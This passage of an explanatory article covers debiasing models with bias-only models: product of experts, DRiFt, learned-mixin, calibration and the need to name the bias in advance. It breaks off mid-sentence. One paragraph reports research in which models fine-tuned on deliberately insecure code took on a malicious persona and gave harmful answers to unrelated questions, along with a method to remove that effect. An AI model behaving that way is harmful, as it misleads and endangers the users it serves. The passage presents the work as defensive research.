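# Debiasing models with a bias-only model: product of experts, bias ensembles and the need to know the bias in advance

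## Shortcuts in training data and the bias-only model

Debiasing with a bias-only model is a family of machine learning methods that discourage a model from relying on shortcuts. Models trained on flawed datasets often learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in that dataset but not elsewhere. Researchers first train a deliberately limited model, the bias-only model, which can use little except the shortcut. They then train the model they want, the main model, in combination with it, so that the main model gains little by learning the same shortcut. After training, they discard the bias-only model. The methods appeared in 2019 for language tasks and for answering questions about images, and later work extended them to the reward models that score a chatbot's responses during training. The original methods require someone who can describe the shortcut before training starts.

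### Natural language inference

Many of the early experiments use natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first dataset big enough to train neural networks on the task, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). About 2,500 crowd workers wrote its hypotheses. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true caption, "Some puppies are running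 to catch a stick" as the possible one, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the false one. The corpus has 570,152 pairs, spread almost evenly over the three labels.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres of American English, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. Their corpus, MultiNLI or MNLI, has 433,000 pairs. Its training data covers only five of the genres, so it has a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched" one from the other five.

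A hypothesis alone should not determine the label, because a sentence such as "The pets are sitting on a couch" can contradict one premise and follow from another. A classifier that never sees the premise should therefore do about as well as one that always gives the most common label, which is right roughly a third of the time. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested this with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in a sentence. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten NLI datasets and beat the most-common-label baseline on six. The first step of DRiFt, the debiasing method in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and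 Wang, 2019), also trains a hypothesis-only classifier, using BERT, a pretrained language model.

| Hypothesis-only classifier | SNLI (commonest label) | MNLI matched (commonest label) |
|---|---|---|
| fastText, Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0% (34.3%) | 53.9% (35.4%) |
| Recurrent network, Poliak and colleagues | 69.0% (34.3%) | 55.5% (35.5%) |
| BERT, He and colleagues | 61.8% (34.2%) | 52.5% (35.4%) |

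The shortcuts come from how people write three sentences quickly. To contradict a caption, workers used "nobody", "no" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out nearly any activity. For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a detail such as "tall" or "sad". For an entailed sentence, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Gururangan and colleagues note that the worked example in the SNLI instructions contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause, and that it probably primed the workers. Length is also a clue to the label, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral.

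Models that see both sentences benefit from the same cues. Gururangan and colleagues retrained three such models, and the best scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set. It scored 93.4% on the examples that fastText had classified correctly without the premise, and 72.7% on the rest. Because 72.7% is far above the third expected from guessing, the model had learned something about inference, but its overall accuracy overstated how much.

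Labels are easier to predict from the hypothesis alone when language models write the hypotheses instead of crowd workers. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the original SNLI instructions. Hypothesis-only BERT classifiers reached between 86% and 96% accuracy on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI in the same set-up. GPT-4 often contradicted a caption with the phrase "swimming in a pool", which occurs more than 10,000 times in the 133,629 training pairs in its dataset.

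### What makes a feature a bias

He and colleagues turned these observations into a definition. Suppose an input *x* has two parts: *b(x)*, the suspect feature, and *g(x)*, the content that really goes with the label *y*. Let *p* stand for probabilities in the training data and *q* for probabilities in the data the model meets afterwards. The link between *g(x)* and the label stays the same in both. The feature *b(x)* is a dataset bias if

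*p(y | b(x)) ≠ q(y | b(x))*,

that is, if the feature predicts the label differently after training. The feature itself may be exactly as common as before, *p(b(x)) = q(b(x))*. People who use an NLI system may write "not" as often as crowd workers did, only without the crowd workers' reason for writing it. A model that has tied negation to contradiction will then report that "I love dogs" contradicts "I don't love cats".

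Ordinary testing cannot expose a model that relies on a shortcut. It measures in-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on held-out data drawn in the same way as the training data, and the shortcut works as well on that data as it did in training. Researchers therefore build challenge sets, on which relying on a particular bias gives wrong answers. One of them, HANS, contains pairs of sentences that share their words but often differ in meaning.

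The definition also explains why the methods depend on prior knowledge. Whether a feature is a bias depends on *q*, and nobody has examples from *q* during training. He et al. say that good performance on *q* is impossible without further information, which they take from people who already know the dataset's weaknesses. A known bias is one that someone can describe well enough to model beforehand.

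A correlation can exist in the training data without a given model using it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that the word "never" is associated with contradiction in MNLI at an odds ratio of 2.86. To test whether a trained model relied on such cues, they had a language model rewrite sentences to remove the cue while keeping the correct label, then measured how much the prediction changed. They found that BERT depended on cues for contradiction that RoBERTa, a close relative trained on the same data, did not use.

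Deleting the cue from the text usually doesn't work, because the cue also carries meaning. As He and colleagues write, "It is not the features that are biased but their relation with the label". For example, one SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men, and the contradicting hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Removing "not" would also remove the contradiction.

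Deleting the easy examples can create a new shortcut. Gururangan et al. observe that if every contradiction containing "no" is removed from the training set, the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, so a model can learn to treat it as evidence against contradiction. Models also learn real facts from the easy examples, such as that a dog is an animal. When He et al. dropped every training example that the hypothesis-only classifier got right, BERT's accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test set fell from 90.8% to 71.2%. When they kept all the examples and changed the training loss instead, it fell only to 89.8%.

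### Multiplying two models' probabilities

A classifier produces one raw score per label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the first label is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss, and an example whose loss is already near zero changes them very little.

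The bias-only methods compute this loss on the combined output of two models. Most of them combine the outputs with a product of experts (PoE), which Hinton proposed in *Products of Experts* (1999). A PoE multiplies the models' probabilities and rescales the results to sum to one, whereas the more familiar mixture takes a weighted average. Suppose one model gives entailment, neutral and contradiction the probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and a second gives them 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. Their equally weighted average is 0.30, 0.47 and 0.23, and their rescaled product is 0.18, 0.80 and 0.02. The average gives contradiction a substantial probability even though the first model nearly ruled it out, but in a product, one model's very low probability is enough to keep the result low. The product is also more concentrated on one label than either input, because only neutral had a fairly high probability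 in both.

Hinton wanted this sharpness for modelling complicated data, where each expert could enforce one constraint. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) gives the example of sentences, where one expert could ensure that tenses agree and another that subject and verb agree in number. Statisticians already multiplied probabilities in logarithmic opinion pools, which take weighted averages of log probabilities. They had mostly looked for the best weights for finished models, whereas Hinton trained the experts together.

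Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He and colleagues adapted this multiplication to debiasing at about the same time, using the same two-stage method. First, they train the bias-only model on the training set, restricting its inputs or design so that it can learn little besides the shortcut. Then they freeze its parameters, multiply its probabilities by the main model's on every training example, and train the main model using the loss computed on the product. At test time they use only the main model. Any training set-up of this form is called a bias ensemble.

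When a training pair has "not" in its hypothesis and is labelled contradiction, the bias-only model already puts most of its probability on contradiction, so the product is nearly right and the main model learns little from the pair. If the hypothesis contains "not" but the premise entails it, the bias-only model shifts the product towards the wrong label. The main model can then reduce the loss only by putting a high probability on entailment, which requires evidence other than the negation.

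The method depends on how well the bias-only model captures the bias. Researchers can restrict that model's input by hiding the premise or by supplying only a few hand-made features, such as the share of words the two sentences have in common. He et al. warn that a restricted input can miss part of the bias and can also contain useful information. In their experiments, a classifier that saw both sentences as unordered bags of words scored 81.2% on SNLI, presumably in large part by using useful information. When they used it as the bias-only model, an older main model that ignores word order fell from 85.3% to 62.6% on the ordinary test set, because training had discouraged it from learning nearly everything it was able to learn.

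### Dataset bias and social prejudice

"Bias" in this literature means a statistical shortcut, and most of these biases, such as the one about "not", involve no unfairness to anyone. Clark and colleagues distinguish their problem from fairness research, which often tries to remove a feature such as gender or ethnicity from a model's internal representations. The biases they study involve features that the task needs, so a model cannot simply ignore those features.

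A dataset can be biased in both senses. SNLI contains words that give away the label, and it also contains stereotypes about gender, race and age. Proebsting and Poliak found similar gender stereotypes in the versions that language models wrote, where words for men tended to appear alongside violence, work and physical activity.

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied tweets that annotators had labeled toxic or harmless. Markers of African American English correlated with the toxic label, and classifiers learned to flag harmless tweets in that dialect. The researchers built a bias-only model whose only input was a tweet's estimated dialect, and combined it with the main model through the learned-mixin. This is a variant of the product of experts in which the main model also learns how much weight to give the bias-only model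 on each example. The share of harmless African American English tweets that the main model flagged fell only from 16.8% to 16.1%.

Correcting the labels worked better. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 rephrase the toxic-labelled tweets in white-aligned English, and changed a tweet's label to harmless if a classifier found the rephrased version harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, and the rate fell to 12.7%. They present the method as a proof of concept and advise against using the automatic translations in practice. A bias ensemble still trains the main model to reproduce the labels it is given. That matters less in SNLI, where the sample is lopsided but the labels are mostly correct, than in the tweets, where some of the labels reflected prejudice.

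### The age of the evidence

Most of the founding experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and used BERT, RoBERTa or older, smaller networks, so they are an outdated guide to what current systems can do. They remain useful for studying the mechanism because the models are small enough to retrain many times under controlled conditions. Ravuru and Srivastava still chose BERT and RoBERTa in 2026.

Larger models still learn shortcuts. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-2 language models on facts phrased so that each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly in the familiar pattern and 40% when the same facts were phrased in another subject's pattern. The smallest, with 1 billion, scored 93% and 42%, so the larger model did no better on unfamiliar patterns. Tests on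 existing models, including Llama-4-Maverick and GPT-4o, also found signs that they link sentence patterns to subjects. In the paper's illustration, a model that answers "France" when asked where Paris is located gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

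## How the product-of-experts loss removes a planted cue

He et al. first tested DRiFt on a shortcut they had planted themselves, so they knew which examples it affected and how well a model does without it. They put "entailment and", "neutral and" or "contradiction and" in front of every hypothesis in SNLI. In the training data, the label in this phrase was correct with a chosen probability, called the cheating rate, and otherwise drawn at random. In the test set it was always random, so a model that read only the phrase would be right about a third of the time.

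The bias-only model was the hypothesis-only BERT classifier. A classifier that saw only the phrase would have been more exact, but He and colleagues wanted to imitate the usual situation, in which people suspect a problem with the hypotheses but cannot say exactly what it is. They used three main models: BERT, an older network called Decomposable Attention (DA) that compares words without regard to their order, and ESIM, a recurrent network that reads both sentences in order. They trained each model with and without DRiFt at a range of cheating rates.

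### The combined prediction and its gradient

Let *p* now stand for the main model's list of class probabilities on one example, and *b* for the bias-only model's. Clark and colleagues write the combined prediction as

*p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)*.

Adding log probabilities multiplies the probabilities, and the softmax rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the product of experts. Adding the two models' logits gives the same result. If the main model's logits are *m* and the bias-only model's are *w*, then log *p* and log *b* are *m* and *w*, each minus its own constant, which is the same for every class. Subtracting such constants doesn't change the softmax, so *p̂ = softmax(m + w)*.

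He and colleagues start from this second form, hence the name DRiFt, short for "Debias by Residual Fitting". In statistics, a residual is the part of a target that an earlier model leaves unexplained. Here the bias-only model's logits are a fixed part of the sum, so the main model has to supply the rest.

The loss on an example whose correct class is *y* is the negative logarithm of *p̂* for that class:

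*L = −(m_y + w_y) + log Σ_k exp(m_k + w_k)*.

To see how training changes the main model, differentiate this with respect to one of its logits, *m_j*, holding *w* fixed. The first term contributes −1 if *j* is the correct class and nothing otherwise. The second contributes exp(*m_j* + *w_j*) divided by the sum over all classes, which is *p̂_j*. The gradient is therefore

*∂L/∂m_y = p̂_y − 1* for the correct class, and *∂L/∂m_j = p̂_j* for every other class.

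Ordinary cross-entropy has the same gradient, with *p* in place of *p̂*. In parallel work, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) reached an equivalent expression in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, but trained the two models together instead of one after the other.

Gradient descent raises the correct logit in proportion to 1 − *p̂_y* and lowers each of the others in proportion to its *p̂_j*. Suppose the main model has learned nothing yet and gives each of three classes a probability of one third, while the bias-only model gives them 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The combined prediction is then the same as the bias-only model's.

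| Training set-up | Correct class | Push on logit 1 | Push on logit 2 | Push on logit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, or uniform *b* | 1 | +0.667 | −0.333 | −0.333 |
| *b* = (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 1 | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| *b* = (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 2 | −0.90 | +0.95 | −0.05 |

When the bias-only model is right, the push on the correct logit falls from 0.667 to 0.10, so the example has little influence on the main model. The push rises to 0.95 when the bias-only model gives the correct class a probability of 0.05. If the bias-only model spreads its probability evenly, it adds the same amount to every logit, and the main model trains as it would without the bias-only model.

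The extra push on a counterexample, where the bias points to the wrong label, also lasts longer. Suppose the main model in the last row of the table has since learned to give class 2 a probability of 0.90 and each other class 0.05. Ordinary training would then push the correct logit by only 0.10. In the ensemble, the combined probability of class 2 is still only 0.49, so the push is 0.51. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) describe the same effect for a two-class problem, where the main model keeps receiving updates even after it classifies an example correctly if the bias-only model is confidently wrong.

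### Why the pushes cancel

The method removes the cue because the small updates from the many easy examples and the large updates from the counterexamples add up to zero. Making the updates on the easy examples smaller would not be enough by itself, because there are so many of those examples.

Suppose a phrase planted in 100 training examples names the correct label in 90 of them and a wrong label in the other 10. The main model starts by giving each of three labels an equal probability. Under the ordinary loss, each of the 90 examples pushes the named label's logit up by 0.667, and each of the other 10 pushes it down by 0.333. The net push is about 57 upwards, so the model learns to follow the phrase. The product-of-experts loss combines the main model with a bias-only model that gives the named label a probability of 0.90. The combined probability is then also 0.90, so each of the 90 examples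 pushes the logit up by 0.10 and each of the other 10 pushes it down by 0.90. Both totals are 9, so they cancel, and the main model does not learn to connect the phrase with the label in either direction.

The cancellation works only if the bias-only model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often the bias is right. Suppose the phrase predicts the right label 90% of the time. If the bias-only model gives that label a probability of 0.99, the downward pushes exceed the upward ones by 9 over 100 examples, and the main model learns to treat the phrase as evidence against the label. If the probability is 0.70, a net upward push of 20 remains, and the main model still learns part of the shortcut.

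Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, proved a general version for problems with two equally common classes. Once the bias-only model's calibration error exceeds a certain threshold, the main model agrees less often with the correct reasoning as the error grows. They found poor calibration in two bias-only models from earlier work, one for MNLI and one for FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to be checked against Wikipedia. Rescaling the bias-only model's probabilities before training the main model improved accuracy on the challenge sets. Clark and colleagues add that the bias-only model must not overfit its training examples, because it makes its predictions on those same examples, although a model this simple rarely overfits.

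He et al. give a second interpretation of the loss. In terms of probabilities, it is the ordinary loss, −log *p_y*, plus log Σ_k *b_k p_k* and a constant. The sum Σ_k *b_k p_k* measures how much the two models' predictions overlap. When *b* is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), this sum is 0.815 for a main model that copies the bias-only model and 0.333 for one that gives the three labels equal probability. Less overlap lowers the loss, so training rewards the main model for disagreeing with the bias-only model wherever the correct label allows it.

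### Results at different cheating rates

Ordinary training worked fairly well when the cheating rate was low. Test accuracy dropped sharply above a rate of 0.6, and at 0.9 it was about 20 points lower than for the same models with no planted phrase. BERT was slightly more robust than the two older networks. With DRiFt, the largest drop at any cheating rate was about 5 points.

On SNLI without the planted phrase, however, DRiFt scored lower than standard training, by 1.0 point with BERT, 1.4 with DA and 1.7 with ESIM. Training also took longer, with BERT needing eight passes through the data instead of four, and DA and ESIM needing 80 instead of 30, as expected when most examples produce small updates. Someone who uses DRiFt as a precaution, without knowing whether a strong cue is present, accepts both drawbacks.

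He and colleagues tested how much better the method could do with an ideal bias-only model, one that recognises only the planted cue. On examples where the phrase was deliberately set to match the label, this model gives the correct label a probability of 1, so the combined probability is also 1 and the gradient is zero. On the rest it predicts all three labels equally, and the gradient is the same as in ordinary training. Training with this model is therefore equivalent to deleting the examples where the cue was set to match. The researchers ran that version too, and it beat ordinary training at every rate. Its accuracy still fell at high rates, but only because few examples remained (about 55,000 of SNLI's 549,367 training examples at a rate of 0.9). DRiFt with the hypothesis-only model scored lower than this ideal because that model had also learned useful information from the hypotheses,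 which the main model then could not fully learn.

Knowing the phrase would not be enough to build the ideal model. "Contradiction and" looks the same whether the experimenters put it there deliberately or by chance, so a classifier that reads only the phrase must give the same answer in both cases. If the random draw covers all three labels, the phrase names the correct label on about 93% of the training examples at a rate of 0.9, and a well-calibrated classifier would always give that label a probability of 0.93. The cancellation described above would then protect the main model, and the counterexamples would count for more than usual. Outright deletion requires a record of which examples were altered.

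Deletion is also safer here than in natural data. The hypotheses that received a truthful phrase were chosen at random, so the remaining examples are a representative sample of SNLI. In unaltered SNLI, deleting the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right left a skewed sample and lowered BERT's score by almost 20 points.

At a cheating rate of 1, the planted phrase always gives the correct label, and every method fails. Ordinary training does not favour the sentences over the phrase, so the model relies on the phrase and performs at chance on the test set. With DRiFt, the bias-only model predicts every training label perfectly, so the gradient is zero on every example and the main model learns nothing. The loss can only shift weight towards counterexamples, and this dataset has none. He et al. conclude that such a dataset needs new or altered examples.

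In later experiments with ordinary training, a strong planted cue reduced accuracy less consistently than on SNLI, where accuracy fell steeply. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted patterns in the data used to fine-tune Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one dataset, the correct answers to questions about a passage contained an irrelevant date. The researchers compared planting rates of 10% and 90% on nine datasets with three standard training methods, none of which included a bias-only model. The higher rate often reduced accuracy, most clearly where the preferred reply to a question about a passage was always "no answer". On arithmetic problems accuracy hardly changed, and in some set-ups it rose.

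### Why someone has to name the bias

The loss trains the main model not to rely on whatever the bias-only model predicts, whether or not *b* reflects a bias. The researchers determine what that is when they choose the bias-only model's input.

The training data cannot make the choice for them. He and colleagues' definition treats the suspect feature *b(x)* and the genuine content *g(x)* as independent of each other once the label is known. The probability of an example is then

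*p(x, y) = p(y) · p(g(x) | y) · p(b(x) | y)*,

and exchanging the two features leaves the formula as it was. At a cheating rate of 0.9, the phrase gives the correct label about 93% of the time, and BERT gets about 91% of SNLI right from the sentences alone. Anyone who saw only the training set would find two good clues of similar strength. If the task had been to read a verdict that annotators place at the start of a sentence, the same dataset would be sound training material, and the rest of the sentence would be the shortcut.

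Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved this in *ZIN*. Their example has a label and two features, each with two possible values. The first feature matches the label in 75% of the data and the second in 85%, with the following joint frequencies.

| | Second feature matches the label | Second feature does not |
|---|---|---|
| First feature matches the label | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| First feature does not | 21.25% | 3.75% |

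Two different processes could produce this table. In one, the first feature determines the label, with some noise, and the second follows the label 80% of the time in half the data and 90% in the other half. In the other process, the second feature determines the label, and the first follows it 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. Once the halves are mixed, no statistic of the data can distinguish the two processes, and a model that relies on the right feature for one relies on the wrong feature for the other. Lin and colleagues prove that, for any such dataset, a different division into genuine and spurious features would have produced the same data.

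They also tested this with images of coloured digits. In the first dataset, the digit's shape determines the label and its colour is the shortcut. In the second, colour determines the label and shape is the shortcut. At test time, the shortcut agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Outside information | Shape is genuine | Colour is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the genuine feature only | Which feature is genuine | 72.1% | 85.0% |
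| IRM | Which half each example came from | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training | None | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | None | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Learning from Failure | None | 21.2% | 74.2% |

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every part of the data, and it works on both datasets because it is given the division into parts. EIIL tries to infer a division from the mistakes of an ordinary model, assuming that such a model relies mainly on the shortcut. This is true only of the first dataset. A product of experts with a colour-only bias model would have the same weakness. It would steer the main model towards shape, which is right for the first dataset, but in the second dataset shape agrees with the label only one time in ten at test time.

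A larger dataset does not help if it was collected in the same way. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a mathematical model in which the data comes from several environments, each of which can have its own link between the spurious features and the label. If that link is identical in every environment, no amount of data reveals which features are genuine. If it varies enough, the genuine features can be found, and the number of examples needed falls as the variation grows. The SNLI experiment used one cheating rate for the whole training set, so it corresponds to the case where the link is identical everywhere. If half of the data had used a rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.6, and someone had recorded which half each example belonged to, comparing the halves would have exposed the phrase, because its agreement with the label would differ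 between them while the sentences' relationship to the label would stay the same.

The outside knowledge can also be an assumption about how shortcuts behave. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) studied language models fine-tuned to write insecure code. The training code came from a prompt that asked for deliberately hidden flaws, so every example combines the task of writing vulnerable code with the persona of a malicious programmer. They point out that the two are statistically indistinguishable within the dataset, and models trained on it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. To separate the two without labels, the researchers assumed that the persona changes the model in one consistent direction, that the task is varied, and that the persona is much less probable under the pretrained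 model than the task is. Under these assumptions, the strongest single direction in the weight changes from a first, naive fine-tune reveals the persona. They then repeated the fine-tuning while blocking changes in that direction, which removed the harmful answers from a 32-billion-parameter model. The model still performed the coding task 98% as well as after the naive fine-tune.

This method doesn't require a description of the bias in advance, but it does require the pretrained model's expectations to differ from the dataset in the right way. If the assumptions fail, the mathematical guarantee no longer applies. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that people inspect the direction and judge whether to remove it, so someone who knows the subject may still make the decision, but later in the process.

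Inoculation prompting, a newer technique for language models, follows a logic close to residual fitting. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leaves it out when the model is in use. The developer must therefore know which behaviour to ask for. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) adds such instructions to requests for Python functions, among other tasks. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes the effect mathematically. The instruction raises the log-probability of responses that show the behaviour, and this increase is subtracted from the reward that the training data implies for them. The residual reward does less to make the behaviour a habit. The log-probability that the instruction contributes has much the same function as log *b* in a product of experts.

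### When the bias-only model knows part of the task

Naming the bias is only useful if the bias-only model learns the bias and little else. Xiong and colleagues show what happens otherwise by working out the main model that minimises the loss. If *P(y | x)* is the true probability of each label in the training data given the whole input, the best main model's probabilities are proportional to

*P(y | x) / b_y*.

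Dividing by *b* removes everything that the bias-only model predicts, including real knowledge of the task as well as the shortcut. Suppose that the whole input justifies probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and that the bias-only model reaches 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 by legitimate means, for instance because it has learned that dogs are animals. After division and rescaling, the main model's probabilities are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, so it still gives the right answer but with less confidence than the input justifies. If the bias-only model also predicts 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the best main model gives each label a probability of one third. If the bias-only model is overconfident and predicts 0.95, 0.025 and 0.025, the main model's probability for the correct label falls to 0.19 and its answer is wrong.

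He et al. found the same pattern on the ordinary SNLI test set, which lacks the planted phrase. They compared three bias-only models. One used only the hypothesis, one used hand-made features such as word overlap and negation, and one used both sentences as unordered bags of words.

| Bias-only model (its own accuracy) | BERT | DA | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary training | 90.8% | 85.3% | 88.0% |
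| Hypothesis only (61.8%) | 89.8% | 83.9% | 86.3% |
| Hand-made features (76.7%) | 86.5% | 75.0% | 79.2% |
| Bags of words (81.2%) | 84.7% | 62.6% | 62.3% |

The more accurate the bias-only model was, the more points the main model lost. Some loss is expected even when the bias-only model describes the bias perfectly, because the shortcut helps on this test set. But a bag of words also captures much of the sentences' meaning. With a bag-of-words model as the bias-only model, BERT lost 6 points and ESIM lost almost 26, even though ESIM reads the words in order. He and colleagues attribute the difference partly to capacity, because a stronger model can learn more beyond what the bag of words provides.

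The method can also reduce the weight of examples unnecessarily. It gives an example less weight when the bias-only model gets it right, on the assumption that the main model would have used the same shortcut. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this assumption on MNLI and FEVER. To detect biased examples, they used both models that saw only part of the input and models with limited capacity. In about a third to a half of the examples, the biased model could not predict how the main model would behave, and the two relied on clearly different parts of the text. If the main model would have classified such an example from its meaning, giving the example less weight wastes training data.

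## When planted cues break the method's assumptions

The phrase that He and colleagues planted in SNLI depended only on the label, which suits a product of experts well. Clark and colleagues planted cues in MNLI in three ways, and two of them made one of the standard methods fail. Each version puts the token "0", "1" or "2" in front of the hypothesis, and each token stands for one label ("0" for entailment, for example). The versions differ in how the token relates to the correct label in the training data.

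- **Indicator:** the opening token names the correct label 80% of the time.
- **Excluder:** the opening token names the correct label only 3% of the time, so it almost always rules one label out.
- **Dependent:** a closing token at the end of the hypothesis shows whether the opening token is reliable. In 80% of the examples the closing token is "0", and the opening token names the correct label with 90% probability. In the other 20% the closing token is "1", and the opening token is random.

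The bias-only model reads only the opening token, which captures the whole bias in Indicator and Excluder but only half of it in Dependent. The main model is a recurrent network similar to ESIM. Clark and colleagues tested it on held-out MNLI examples with random opening tokens, and again on the same examples with the cue planted as in training. The table gives accuracy with random tokens first, then accuracy with the planted cue in parentheses. For the last row, they trained the model on examples with random opening tokens, so it shows what the model can achieve when there is no bias to learn.

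| Training method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.4% (86.5%) | 68.1% (83.6%) | 63.2% (87.9%) |
| Reweighting | 75.4% (82.7%) | 70.4% (83.3%) | 69.8% (85.5%) |
| Product of experts | 76.3% (81.3%) | 77.3% (80.4%) | 71.9% (85.0%) |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3% (81.4%) | 77.8% (78.9%) | 75.8% (77.7%) |
| Trained without the bias | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

The gap between the two figures in a cell shows how much the model relies on the cue. On Indicator, the gap is 17 points after ordinary training and 5 points with a product of experts. Even there, the product of experts stays almost 3 points below the model trained without the bias. A likely reason is that the main model learns little from the easy examples, a problem Clark and colleagues raise about their methods in general.

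### The derivation behind the product

Clark and colleagues justify the multiplication with a short derivation. They split the input *x* into the bias *x_b* (here, the opening token) and the rest of the input, *x_r*. *P* denotes the true probabilities in the training data, and ∝ means "equal after rescaling to sum to one over the labels".

1. *P(y | x) = P(y | x_b, x_r)*. This line only splits the input.
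2. *∝ P(y | x_r) · P(x_b | y, x_r)*. This is Bayes' rule with *x_r* held fixed. The divisor it leaves out is the same for every label.
3. *= P(y | x_r) · P(x_b | y)*. This line requires conditional independence: among examples with the same label, the rest of the input must carry no information about the bias.
4. *= P(y | x_r) · P(y | x_b) · P(x_b) / P(y)*. A second use of Bayes' rule brings in *P(y | x_b)*, which is what the bias-only model estimates.
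5. *∝ P(y | x_r) · P(y | x_b) / P(y)*. The factor *P(x_b)* drops out because it is the same for every label.

If the bias-only model supplies *P(y | x_b)*, the main model should learn to supply *P(y | x_r)*, but nothing in its design restricts it to that role. It still receives the whole input, including the opening token, because removing the bias from the data is usually impossible.

Indicator satisfies line 3 because the opening token of an entailed pair is "0" 80% of the time, whatever the sentences contain. In Dependent, the opening token of an entailed pair is "0" 90% of the time if the closing token is "0", but a third of the time if the closing token is "1". The closing token belongs to *x_r*, so line 3 is false for Dependent.

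Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, state a closely related condition, that for each label the ratio of *P(y | x)* to *P(y | x_b)* must not change with the value of the bias. In Dependent, the opening token is right 79% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1/3). If a pair ends in "1" and its sentences give no clue, entailment has a probability of one third, and its ratio is 0.42 when the opening token is "0" and about 3.1 when it is "1" or "2".

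The derivation ends by dividing by *P(y)*, the share of each label in the training data, but the product of experts omits this factor. Clark and colleagues justify the omission differently for each kind of task. The three labels in MNLI are equally common, so dividing by *P(y)* changes nothing. In their question-answering tasks, the bias-only model cannot easily learn how common each answer is, and for questions about images they want to remove that information anyway.

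The omission matters when some labels are more common than others. Suppose 80% of the examples have one label and 20% the other, and the bias-only model has learned only these proportions. Its probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 then account for the imbalance, and the main model learns to treat the two labels as equally likely when it has no other evidence. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) restore the factor in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*. They add the log of the label proportions once to the ensemble, and again to the main model's output at test time.

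They also train the two models to be conditionally independent, which the earlier method assumed they were. They fit each model's final layer to predict as well as it can on its own, and the ensemble multiplies the two models' predictions. If both models use the same clue, the product counts it twice. With two equally common labels, for instance, a clue that justifies a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.99 in the product. This overconfidence raises the loss, so training tends to remove the clue from one of the models.

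Leaving out the division by *P(y)* suits some goals. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, aim for the highest group-balanced accuracy, which is the average accuracy over all combinations of a label and a bias value, weighted equally. During training they add log *P(y, x_b)* to the main model's logits. For each example, this differs from log *P(y | x_b)* by the same constant for every label, so the softmax gives the same result as a product of experts without the division. They prove that this loss leads to the highest group-balanced accuracy if each input has one definite bias value. The division is still needed if the model will be used on data with the original label proportions.

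### Why reweighting fails on Excluder

Reweighting uses the bias-only model without an ensemble. Clark and colleagues multiply the loss on each training example by

*1 − b_y*,

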